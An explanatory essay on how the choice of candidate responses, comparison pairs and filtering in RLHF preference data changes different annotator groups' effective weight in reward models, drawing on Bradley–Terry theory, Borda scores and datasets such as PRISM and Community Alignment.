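# How the choice of candidate responses affects annotators' weight in AI preference data

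## How comparisons become rewards, and what effective weight means

Preference data record people's choices between outputs of an AI model. Developers of large language models use these data to train for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or tone. People, usually paid annotators, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer derives a numerical score from many thousands of these picks, then trains the model further to favor responses that score highly. Annotators often disagree, so the score is a compromise between them, and that compromise depends partly on which responses the developer showed them. Changing the selection of responses can therefore give a group of annotators more or less influence over the finished model, even if no annotator has changed their mind.

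### From a prompt to a tuned model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer starts with a prompt, such as a request for advice about a family quarrel, and collects several responses to it. Language models or human writers can produce these responses (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). Each response that annotators may see for the prompt is a candidate response, and together they form the candidate pool. The developer then draws pairs from the pool. The probabilities of drawing each pair make up the comparison distribution, which the developer may plan or which may result from how the sampling software works.

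An annotator then sees a pair of responses and chooses one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is; the one for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale. But Lambert reports in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone currently reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected response.

Next, the developer fits a reward model, typically a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, adjusting it until the chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones. Finally, the developer tunes the language model itself, called the policy, to raise the reward of its responses, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, called the reference policy. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the ideal result of this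 step is that the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how hard the training pushes. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 148 when β = 5, so a small change in the reward model can greatly change what users read.

### What a reward measures

Nearly all of this rests on one formula. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to rate players by their strength, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the history in Fang, Han and colleagues' *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a reward r(y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y to y′ at

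P(y over y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If response A has reward 2 and response B has reward 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the difference or the prediction, so no number of comparisons can determine the zero point. Multiplying the original rewards by 3 keeps A ahead of B but raises the difference to 3 and the prediction to 95%, so people should choose A much more consistently.

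The size of a reward difference thus reflects how consistently a person chooses one response over the other, which depends on both the difference in underlying quality and the noise in their choices. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) divides the quality difference by a noise parameter before applying the sigmoid. A 73% rate of choosing A fits utilities that differ by 1 with a noise of 1 just as well as utilities that differ by 5 with a noise of 5. The higher noise might come from a person being tired or skimming the text. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, states that multiplying the reward weights and the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged.

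Shah and colleagues assume that the choice noise, the inconsistency of a person's choices, is known. An ordinary reward model has no noise parameter. It in effect fixes the noise at 1, so it returns a person's utility divided by their choice noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise vary between responses. Because comparisons alone cannot separate reward from noise, the paper adds a second kind of data, judgements of single responses against fixed thresholds.

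### Utilities without a common unit

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. An observer can't tell from these two choices which preference is stronger. Repeated choices help a little. If the person picks apples over oranges 95% of the time and bananas over grapes 73% of the time, and is about equally careful with both questions, then under the Bradley–Terry model the apple preference is roughly three times as strong. We can't compare two people this way, because we don't know whether they are equally careful.

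Economists faced a deeper version of this problem long before language models. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Answering requires comparing gains across people, and adding up their utilities makes sense only if they are in the same units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* likens a change of scale to measuring a length in inches instead of centimetres. The change is harmless if everyone makes it together, but if each person's scale can change separately, adding their utilities is no longer meaningful.

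Suppose Ann gets 3 more units of utility from A than from B, and Ben gets 2 more from B than from A. A then has the higher total. If we record Ben's utilities and his choice noise in units half as large, his gain from B becomes 4 and B has the higher total, but the model still predicts the same behaviour from Ben.

Some economists, most influentially Lionel Robbins, concluded that comparing one person's gains with another's is meaningless. Harsanyi thought this an exaggeration. People estimate each other's gains all the time from what they know of human psychology and of the other person's tastes and background, and these estimates can be wrong without being meaningless. That seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem for preference data, because a file of chosen and rejected responses lacks the knowledge Harsanyi relies on. Extra signals such as response time are also hard to compare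 between people. Faster answers often go with stronger preferences, but people also differ in how fast they read, so Kaufmann and colleagues suggest comparing response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by a single annotator.

### One reward model or many

A developer can put everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fit a single function to it, called a pooled reward model. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models each annotator as having their own reward function and Bradley–Terry probabilities. The fitting procedure has no information about who made which choice, so it can recover only the average of these probabilities across annotators.

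Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can have identical average choice probabilities and still differ in total welfare. For instance, in one population everybody chooses A over B 51.4% of the time. In another, 60% of people choose A 85% of the time and the other 40% choose it only 1% of the time, so the average is also 51.4%. If everyone has the same choice noise, so that utilities are comparable, the average gain from A is slightly positive in the first population (about 0.06) and clearly negative in the second (about −0.8). A pooled model would return the same rewards for both.

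Some evidence suggests that pooled models fail to reflect disagreement among annotators in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that standard reward models assign similar reward gaps between responses whether annotators agree or split.

The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each annotator or group and then combine the results, usually by averaging. This keeps the disagreement visible, but each model has fewer comparisons to learn from. It also makes the problem of units explicit, because each model's rewards are in units of its own annotator's noise.

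### Effective weight and exchange rate

Each design needs a different measure of influence. For a pooled model, the natural measure uses a contested pair, which is two responses that different groups rank in opposite orders. A group's effective weight is its share of the total pull on the pair's scores, counting pull in both directions. Its headcount share is its proportion of the annotators.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The contested pair is A and B. A response's Borda score is how often it beats a response picked at random from the pool, counting half a win when it is compared with itself. Under ideal conditions, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

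If the draws are equally likely to be A, B or C, a member of the majority gives A a lead over B of one third. A member of the minority gives B a lead over A of two thirds, because their ranking puts C between the two, which widens the gap. Multiplying each lead by the group's share of annotators gives pulls of 0.20 towards A and 0.27 towards B. The minority's effective weight is 57%, and B wins. If C instead comes up in only one draw in ten, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the pulls become 0.27 towards A and 0.22 towards B. The minority's effective weight falls to 45%, and A wins.

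With separate models, the useful quantity is the exchange rate, which is how much a response's combined score moves when one annotator's utility for it rises by one unit. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, each treated as a single annotator. The first gains 2 more units of utility from A than from B, and the second gains 2 more from B than from A, measured in a common unit, so the stakes are equal. But the first group chooses more consistently, with choice noise of 1 compared with 2 for the second. Their fitted reward differences are therefore 2 and 1, and the average of the two models favours A. An extra unit of utility moves the combined score by 0.5 if it belongs to the first group and by 0.25 if it belongs to the second. Normalisation, which means dividing each group's rewards by their range or standard deviation before averaging, replaces the noise in this calculation with a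 quantity that depends on the candidate pool.

An exchange rate depends on the unit chosen for utility, but proportional changes in it do not. If a new set of candidates halves one group's exchange rate and leaves the other group's unchanged, the first group has lost half its influence relative to the other, whatever the units.

### Distorted compared with what?

Whether a weight of 57% is too much for a group that makes up 40% of the annotators depends on how much weight the group should have, and there are at least three defensible answers. In the earlier example, suppose that for the 60% majority, the gap between A and B is a fifth of the distance between their best and worst responses. For the 40% minority, who rank B highest and A lowest, the gap is the whole distance. Suppose also that someone with perfect knowledge found the majority's whole range to be ten times as wide as the minority's,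 because the topic matters more to the majority.

| Benchmark | What counts equally | Weight of the 60% | Weight of the 40% | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | each person | 60% | 40% | A |
| Equal range | each person's distance from worst to best | 23% | 77% | B |
| True welfare | each unit of utility | 75% | 25% | A |

A claim that an effective weight is distorted is incomplete without a benchmark. For example, an effective weight of 57% for the minority is too high if the benchmark is headcount, too low if it is equal range, and more than double the correct weight if it is true welfare.

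Headcount has the great practical advantage of not requiring knowledge of anyone's utilities, but it ignores how much people care. Equal range takes some account of intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one possible defence, which is that welfare consists in getting what one wants, so a person's most and least preferred outcomes can serve as fixed points for comparison. This approach has trouble with expensive tastes and with people who have learned to want little. Preference data adds another difficulty, because someone's best and worst responses among a dozen candidates may be far from their best and worst among all possible responses.

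Comparisons do not reveal true welfare, which is what a utilitarian would want to maximise. Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how far a choice-based method can fall short of maximising it when every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1. With one comparison per annotator, the worst-case loss for any method grows at least in proportion to how consistently people choose, because near-certain choices show which of two responses someone prefers but very little about how strongly they prefer it.

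### When the choice of pairs affects only precision

Much of the practical work on preference data ignores these issues. Conitzer and colleagues observe that RLHF methods assume human choices reflect a single true reward function, with some noise. Under this assumption, annotators are interchangeable and any disagreement between them is measurement error. This is a sensible starting point for many tasks, and Halpern and colleagues grant that the approach has worked well where evaluators largely agree.

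On that assumption, the choice of pairs is a technical matter. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if the choice probabilities follow a Bradley–Terry model that the reward model can represent, the best fit recovers them for every pair in the data, regardless of how often it occurs. Suppose responses A, B and C have shared rewards of 4, 2 and 0. A developer who shows only A against B and B against C will find two gaps of 2 and can infer the gap of 4 between A and C.

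The selection does change how many comparisons the developer needs. Shah and colleagues treat each comparison as a link between two items and bound the estimation error by how well connected the resulting network is. Better-connected networks give smaller errors, and if the network splits into separate pieces, the developer can't place those pieces on one scale. Pukdee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations, where very easy or very hard comparisons produced poorly connected data and inaccurate rewards. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) similarly treats pair selection as a way to get more stable rewards than random sampling gives.

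But this assumption is easy to break, even when annotators don't disagree about which response is better. If half the annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and the other half answer at random, the whole group chooses A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69%, and A over C 74%. No Bradley–Terry model can match all three figures, because one that matches the first two must predict 83% for A over C.

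Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases the fit converges to the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears. More data does not remove the discrepancy. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the model held and 6.6 when it did not. The selection of pairs determines which errors remain. If annotators mostly compare A with C, the fit predicts that pair accurately but gives A about a 63% chance of being preferred to B. If they mostly compare neighbouring responses, it predicts those pairs accurately but overstates the probability that A is preferred to C by nine percentage points.

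## Generating the candidate responses

Before annotators compare any responses, the developer decides which models will answer each prompt, how much randomness to allow, how many responses to produce and whether to include one written by a person. After the annotators finish, many developers also delete pairs that look too close or too disputed. Together these choices determine which disagreements can affect the reward model.

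### Common procedures

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of possible tokens according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. At temperature 0 the model gives almost the same response every time, and at temperature 1 it samples from its probabilities unchanged. The simplest way to get several candidate responses is to run one model several times on the same prompt at a temperature above 0.

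*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank outputs from its own models for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of these outputs came from models that had learned to imitate human demonstrations. To get more variety, Meta took the two responses to each prompt from different variants of its model and varied the temperature, according to *Llama 2* (2023). It also collected new comparisons with each new version of the model, because a reward model can become inaccurate on responses unlike those it learned from. The candidate responses therefore depend on the model being trained, which creates feedback effects.

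More recent datasets mix models from several developers. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 17 models and always paired responses from two different ones. It has over 40,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people. *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, has 4,099 pairs with responses from five models. Some datasets don't use models at all. Stanford Human Preferences, for example, contains only text that people wrote (*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, 2024).

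### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to capture disagreement in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to chatbots, often about their values or about controversial subjects. Each participant wrote an opening prompt and saw up to four responses from a set of 21 models. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that they would not anchor on it. The researchers also told the models to stay within 50 words, to keep length from swaying the ratings.

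The slider records how strong each preference is, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

After the opening turn, participants continued with the model they had rated highest, rating two samples from it at each later turn. These samples were more alike in style and content than the opening responses, and their scores were closer together. A participant who disliked all four opening responses therefore spent the rest of the conversation rating samples from the model whose response they had disliked least.

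Even so, the participants wanted different things. In the representative US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice against three randomly chosen rivals.

Two years later, 530 of the participants came back for a follow-up. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had tuned one model on everyone's pooled preferences and another to adapt to each person's own ratings. In blind conversations, participants preferred both to an off-the-shelf model, but the personalised model did only marginally better than the pooled one. We would expect this if the original responses had been too similar for people to show how their preferences differed from one another's, or if each person had given too few ratings. The experiment varied the training method but not the candidate responses, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

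### Preferences that no candidate can reveal

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one.

Suppose 40% of annotators want a religious reply, but the model writes one only 4% of the time. If the developer draws two responses independently, the chance of getting one religious and one secular reply is about 8%. Nearly all the other pairs consist of two secular replies. Annotators who want a religious reply still have to pick one, so they go by warmth or length, perhaps just as the other annotators do. Their choices in those pairs don't show that they wanted a religious reply.

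Changing how the reward model is fitted can't make up for a kind of reply that is missing from the comparisons. Suppose two reward functions agree on the score of every secular reply, but one gives religious replies a reward of 5 and the other gives them −5. If no comparison includes a religious reply, both functions predict the data equally well. Counting the religious annotators' choices ten times wouldn't help distinguish the two functions, and neither would fitting a separate reward model to those choices.

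The comparisons on this prompt provide no evidence about how annotators would judge a religious reply, but the reward model will still score one by extrapolating from other features and other prompts. This may work well if religious and secular replies were often compared elsewhere in the data. Other kinds of evidence can also help. For instance, PRISM asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI should behave.

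The gap also favours people who like the model's default style, because tuning can preserve that style without any comparisons that favour it. If the reward model scores both kinds of reply equally, tuning leaves their relative probabilities where they were in the reference policy, and the model still writes religious replies 4% of the time.

Letting annotators reject every candidate can reveal such gaps. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when chatbots should apply a user's remembered preferences, had two annotators mark all the acceptable replies in 400 situations. At least one of them found nothing acceptable in 46 situations, and both found nothing in 20. A forced choice would have produced a winner every time. HelpSteer3-Preference lets annotators choose "Neither response is valid", but Wang and colleagues delete any pair for which even one person chose it. This is sensible if both responses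 are broken, but it deletes evidence of a gap if the annotator objected to something the responses had in common.

### The Community Alignment study

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how often these gaps occur. They surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast, and chose one of four responses. One was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. The researchers selected the other three to cover a range of values, one at each end and one in between.

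Most of the prompts used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as autonomy and diversity.

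The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each at temperature 1, and used GPT-4o to label the values expressed in the responses. Its labels were correct 80–91% of the time on responses with known labels. People's scores varied widely within each of the five countries, though the countries were similar overall. The models' English responses fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores.

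The 41% figure probably overstates how poorly the models serve people. Zhang and colleagues left out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama response, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. They did this because the default usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. But the exclusion also removes many choices by people who were happy with what a model normally writes. Some of the human variation must also be due to chance. Each person saw only about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, so people's averages would differ even if they chose at random.

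In a second measurement, more directly relevant to preference data, the researchers drew sets of four responses from a single model. Only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival response. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase these rates, since different wording can express the same values. The models tested were current in early 2025, so newer ones may differ.

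The study's remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which each response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The researchers did this with an ordinary prompt that began "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in a single output, so each response can differ from those before it. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

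To find out whether this helps with learning, they took opening prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidates. In each set GPT-4o picked the response that best expressed a target value, and the researchers trained models on those picks. They then measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's, so 50% means that training achieved nothing. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model:

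| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Using 21 models instead of one barely helped, but changing the prompt helped a great deal. Negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of four training methods, two Llama model sizes and four values. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by showing it examples.

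These effects are large, but they involve no human preferences, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and graded the trained models. Using the same judge for every set isolates the effect of the candidates, but it doesn't show how well a model would learn from real annotators, who care about many things at once. A judge looking for a single value may also reward responses that exaggerate it.

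The researchers then collected choices from real people for their Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so disagreement on a single prompt is visible. In the first turn, annotators saw three negatively correlated responses and one default Llama response. Including a default shows how people rate what the model would normally write, but a response that appears in every comparison can itself shift the weights.

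Asking for diversity doesn't make a candidate pool neutral, because someone has to decide what should vary. Prompting for diverse values may bring out disagreement about religion but miss disagreement about length or tone. Even on religion and tradition, 40% of the sets had no traditional response.

### When candidates are nearly the same

When candidates are nearly identical, annotators choose almost at random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose rewards for two responses differ by 0.1 will choose the better one 52.5% of the time. It would take about 1,500 repeated choices to distinguish this from coin-flipping with 95% confidence. With a difference of 2, they choose the better response 88% of the time, and a couple of dozen choices are normally enough.

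Pairs of responses that say nearly the same thing are fairly common. In Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues' *Beyond the Binary* (2024), annotators judged 26 of 150 pairs from six datasets to be paraphrases. The best evidence that close choices are unstable comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on chatbots that remember their users. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. Choices they had originally marked "slightly better" were less consistent than those marked "much better". The sample is small, but a larger dataset also suggests that close choices are unstable. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. Stronger preferences were split nearly evenly, with 23.1% for the second and 21.7% for the first.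 Position may therefore affect close decisions, although stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

Random choices between paraphrases do little direct damage to the rewards, because they push the difference between the two responses' rewards towards zero, where it should be. Padmakumar and colleagues found that a reward model's predictions matched people's preferences about as well for paraphrases as for other pairs. The larger problem is that annotators spend time on comparisons that provide no information about what anyone wants.

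A narrow set of candidates can also make a group of annotators look careless. A religious annotator who sees only secular replies may have no strong preference between them and choose differently from one day to the next. A developer who screens annotators for consistency could then remove someone who would have chosen consistently if the candidates had included religious replies.

### Discarding close and disputed pairs

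Developers often delete unreliable choices. Some keep only pairs with a clear preference. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on the "much better" choices. When Kaufmann and colleagues train and evaluate on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair, they ignore the 26% of annotations that are ties.

Others filter by agreement between annotators, which can remove a lot of data. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotion, collected 1,000 pairs of video descriptions for a test set and kept the 380 on which annotators agreed.

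HelpSteer2-Preference combines the two approaches. Annotators score each pair from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie between valid responses. The researchers keep the three scores closest to one another and drop the pair if these still differ by more than two points, which removed 10% of the tasks. Otherwise, they average and round the scores, and drop the pair if the result is zero, as it was for 22% of the samples. HelpSteer3-Preference handles disagreement in much the same way, on the grounds that a large spread suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something.

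Suppose 60% of people would score a contested pair −2 and 40% would score it 2. With three randomly chosen annotators, the pair is kept only if all three agree, which happens 28% of the time. Of the labels that are kept, 77% favour the response the 60% prefer. With five annotators, at least three always agree, so the procedure discards the dissenters' scores and the remaining scores look unanimous. The label then favours the response the 60% prefer 68% of the time. Over many such pairs, the minority's effective weight falls from 40% to 23% with three annotators, or to 32% with five.

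How much this matters depends on why people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* found real disagreement in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, the ratings dataset behind HelpSteer2-Preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Other common causes were formatting, aesthetic taste and ambiguous prompts.

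An agreement filter therefore probably removes mostly differences in taste. These may not be differences between demographic groups, since a preference for short answers need not vary with age or nationality, and there is little direct evidence on this. But people who prefer short answers are also a group, and if they are in the minority, filtering out disagreements about length reduces their influence.

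There is still a good case for filtering, because some disagreements are mistakes, and a reward model that learns from them will be worse for everyone. Wang and colleagues argue that near-zero averages mostly add noise. Their filters raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although deleting disagreements is bound to raise agreement. More persuasively, reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a standard test, while earlier models scored around 70%. However, specialist annotators and harder prompts may explain much of the improvement. The test also counts one response in each pair as correct, so it can't detect the loss of a minority's tastes.

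Developers can save money by choosing carefully which pairs to annotate, but not by deleting pairs after annotation. In simulations for *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, a Bradley–Terry fit on random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat an adaptive method that needed fewer than 2,500 on average. Those simulations gave every item a single true value, so they had no groups of annotators with different preferences whose influence could change. Developers can also save money by replacing people with language models. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs, and language models did so over 90% of the time. The cheaper labels therefore contain less disagreement even before filtering.

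Developers can reduce noise without treating disagreement as noise. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues gave annotators test questions in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. They removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed these or other quality checks. The test questions catch people who aren't reading, but people with unusual tastes can pass them as easily as anyone else.

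## Choosing the pairs for a reward model fitted to everyone

After collecting candidate responses, a developer has to decide which pairs to show annotators and how often. For a pooled reward model on a single prompt, we can calculate exactly how this decision affects each annotator's influence on the result.

### Why the fit follows Borda scores

When every response is compared with every other equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all annotators' pooled choices ranks the responses by how many comparisons each one wins. In the same way, a rating system ranks the players in a round-robin chess tournament by points, because each player faces all the others.

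Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same comparison distribution. Let D(z) be the probability of drawing response z, and let P(y over z) be the proportion of choices between y and z that favour y. Assume also that there is plenty of data and that the reward model can give each response any score.

First, take the best fit and raise the reward of one response, y, by a tiny amount. For each comparator z, this improves the fit if y beats z more often than the model predicts, and worsens it if y wins less often. At the best fit, no such change can help, so the gains and losses must cancel. The predicted wins of y therefore equal its actual wins:

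Σ D(z) · P(y over z) = Σ D(z) · sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y, the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random comparator.

Second, consider the right side as a function of the reward of y. It is the predicted win rate of a response with that reward against the whole pool. Since every response faces the same pool, the function is the same for all of them, and it always rises with the reward. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the two orders are identical. (If the draw produces the same response twice, that adds half a win to both sides and changes nothing.)

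The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century French advocate of giving candidates a point for each rival that a voter ranks below them. Zermelo's 1929 paper already matched predicted wins to actual wins. Bradley and Terry rediscovered this method, as did others, but according to Halpern and colleagues they all assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda's rule in 2009. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) then proved the link for reward models trained on people who disagree, with every pair equally likely. Their proof covers anything that affects choices but isn't included in the model's input, such as who the annotator is and which instructions they received. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*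 that the result also holds for direct preference optimisation.

Because Borda scores depend on the comparison distribution, so does the order of the responses.

### How much each annotator pulls

Take an annotator with a fixed ranking who always picks the response they rank higher. This annotator's contribution to a response's Borda score is the probability of drawing something they rank lower, plus half the probability of drawing the response itself. If they rank a above b, the responses below both count equally for a and b and cancel out. The responses above both count for neither. What remains is

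pull towards a = D(responses ranked between a and b) + ½ · (D(a) + D(b)).

Each annotator's weight on a contested pair is proportional to the sum of two terms: the total comparison probability of the responses they rank between the two, and half the combined comparison probability of the two themselves.

Suppose a user asks a medical question and the pool contains a long answer (a), a medium one (b), a brief one (c) and a single sentence (d). Sixty percent of annotators like thorough answers and rank the pool a, b, c, d. The other 40% like short answers and rank it d, c, b, a. A second pool replaces c and d with e, a clumsily written version of b, and f, an even clumsier one. The 60% rank this pool a, b, e, f. The 40% prefer clumsy writing to a long answer, so they rank it b, e, f, a. All four responses are equally likely in each pool.

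| | Pool a, b, c, d | Pool a, b, e, f |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of each person in the 60% | 0.25 towards a | 0.25 towards a |
| Pull of each person in the 40% | 0.25 towards b | 0.75 towards b |
| Pulls multiplied by group share | 0.15 and 0.10 | 0.15 and 0.30 |
| Effective weights | 60% and 40% | 33% and 67% |
| Higher Borda score | a, by 0.05 | b, by 0.15 |
| Annotators who choose a over b | 60% | 60% |
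| Model's prediction for that figure | 55% | 31% |

Everyone's preference between a and b stayed the same, but adding the two clumsy answers tripled the weight of the people who like short answers, because those people rank both clumsy answers between b and a. In the second pool, b's fitted reward is about 0.78 higher than a's. Under the tuning formula given earlier, this difference multiplies the odds of b relative to a by about 2.2 when β = 1 and by about 49 when β = 5.

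The effect of e and f also depends on how often they are drawn. If a and b are equally common, a regains the lead when e and f together make up less than a fifth of the draws. By contrast, adding a terrible response that both groups rank last would leave fewer comparisons among the other responses but would not change the effective weights.

The rule also limits how small a winning minority can be. A minority has the best chance of winning when it ranks every other response between a and b and the majority ranks none there. With n equally likely responses, it then wins if it makes up more than 1/n of the annotators, which is a quarter for four responses and a tenth for ten.

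With only two responses, no other response can be ranked between them, so effective weight equals headcount share. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this is a problem. A company trains a college admissions chatbot, and most of its customers are well off and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones a great deal. If the pool also contained responses that poorer students ranked between the original two, those students' weight would rise above their headcount share.

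That might be a good thing, because a person who ranks many responses between b and a may well care more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other. Borda scores therefore contain some information about intensity that a headcount ignores. But they also depend on which responses are in the pool. Adding e and f changed the measured intensity for people who like short answers, even though they cared just as much about a and b before.

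Annotators could also exploit the rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's method rewards people for misreporting their preferences. In the second pool, the 60% could pretend to rank the responses a, f, e, b. Each of them would then pull towards a with 0.75 instead of 0.25, and a would rank first.

### When choices are noisy

Real annotators don't always pick the response they like more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator with rewards u pulls towards a by

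Σ D(z) · [sigmoid(u(a) − u(z)) − sigmoid(u(b) − u(z))].

Each term is the annotator's chance of choosing a over the comparator z minus their chance of choosing b over z. If a and b are close together, the term is roughly the gap between them multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid at their distance from z. The slope is 0.25 at a distance of 0, 0.235 at 0.5, 0.105 at 2 and 0.018 at 4.

Suppose Ann prefers response a to response b by 0.2, and Ben prefers b to a by the same amount. Ann thinks both are about 0.5 better than a third response, z, while Ben thinks they are about 4 better. Ann's probability of choosing a over z is about 0.047 higher than her probability of choosing b over z. Ben's probability is higher for b, but only by about 0.0035, because he nearly always chooses either response over z. His comparisons with z therefore reveal little about which of the two he prefers, and Ann's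 preference counts about 13 times as much as his in these comparisons. A comparator has the most influence on annotators' weights when some people rate it close to the contested pair and others rate it far away.

Shirali and colleagues built an example in which a tiny change in sampling reverses a ranking. Two equally large groups have these rewards:

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
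|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The first two responses are equally common and the third is rare. When the third makes up 2% of the draws, the fit favours the second response, but at 4% it favours the first. More data wouldn't change this, because the result already assumes an unlimited amount.

Group A's effective weight rises only from 49.9% to just over 50%, which is enough to reverse the order because the two groups were almost perfectly balanced. Even if all three responses are equally common, Group A's weight is only about 51%. The example shows that small sampling changes can reverse close decisions, but the clumsy answers e and f changed the weights far more.

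When the responses are equally common, Shirali and colleagues also reverse their order by doubling everyone's choice noise. The average rewards stay at 4.5 for the first response and 5 for the second, but the fitted model ranks the first response higher until the noise is doubled. A developer who hires more careful annotators might therefore get a different ranking from people with the same tastes.

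Noise also affects how much credit a response gets for being someone's favourite. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, one third of users love long summaries, one third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The first two groups value their favourite length at 4, medium at 1 and the opposite length at 0. The third group values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. Yet medium beats each of them 50.3% of the time and gets the highest reward, because tripling the strength of a preference from 1 unit to 3 only about doubles its effect on the choice. Halpern and colleagues mention the common criticism that Borda's rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones with both strong supporters and strong opponents.

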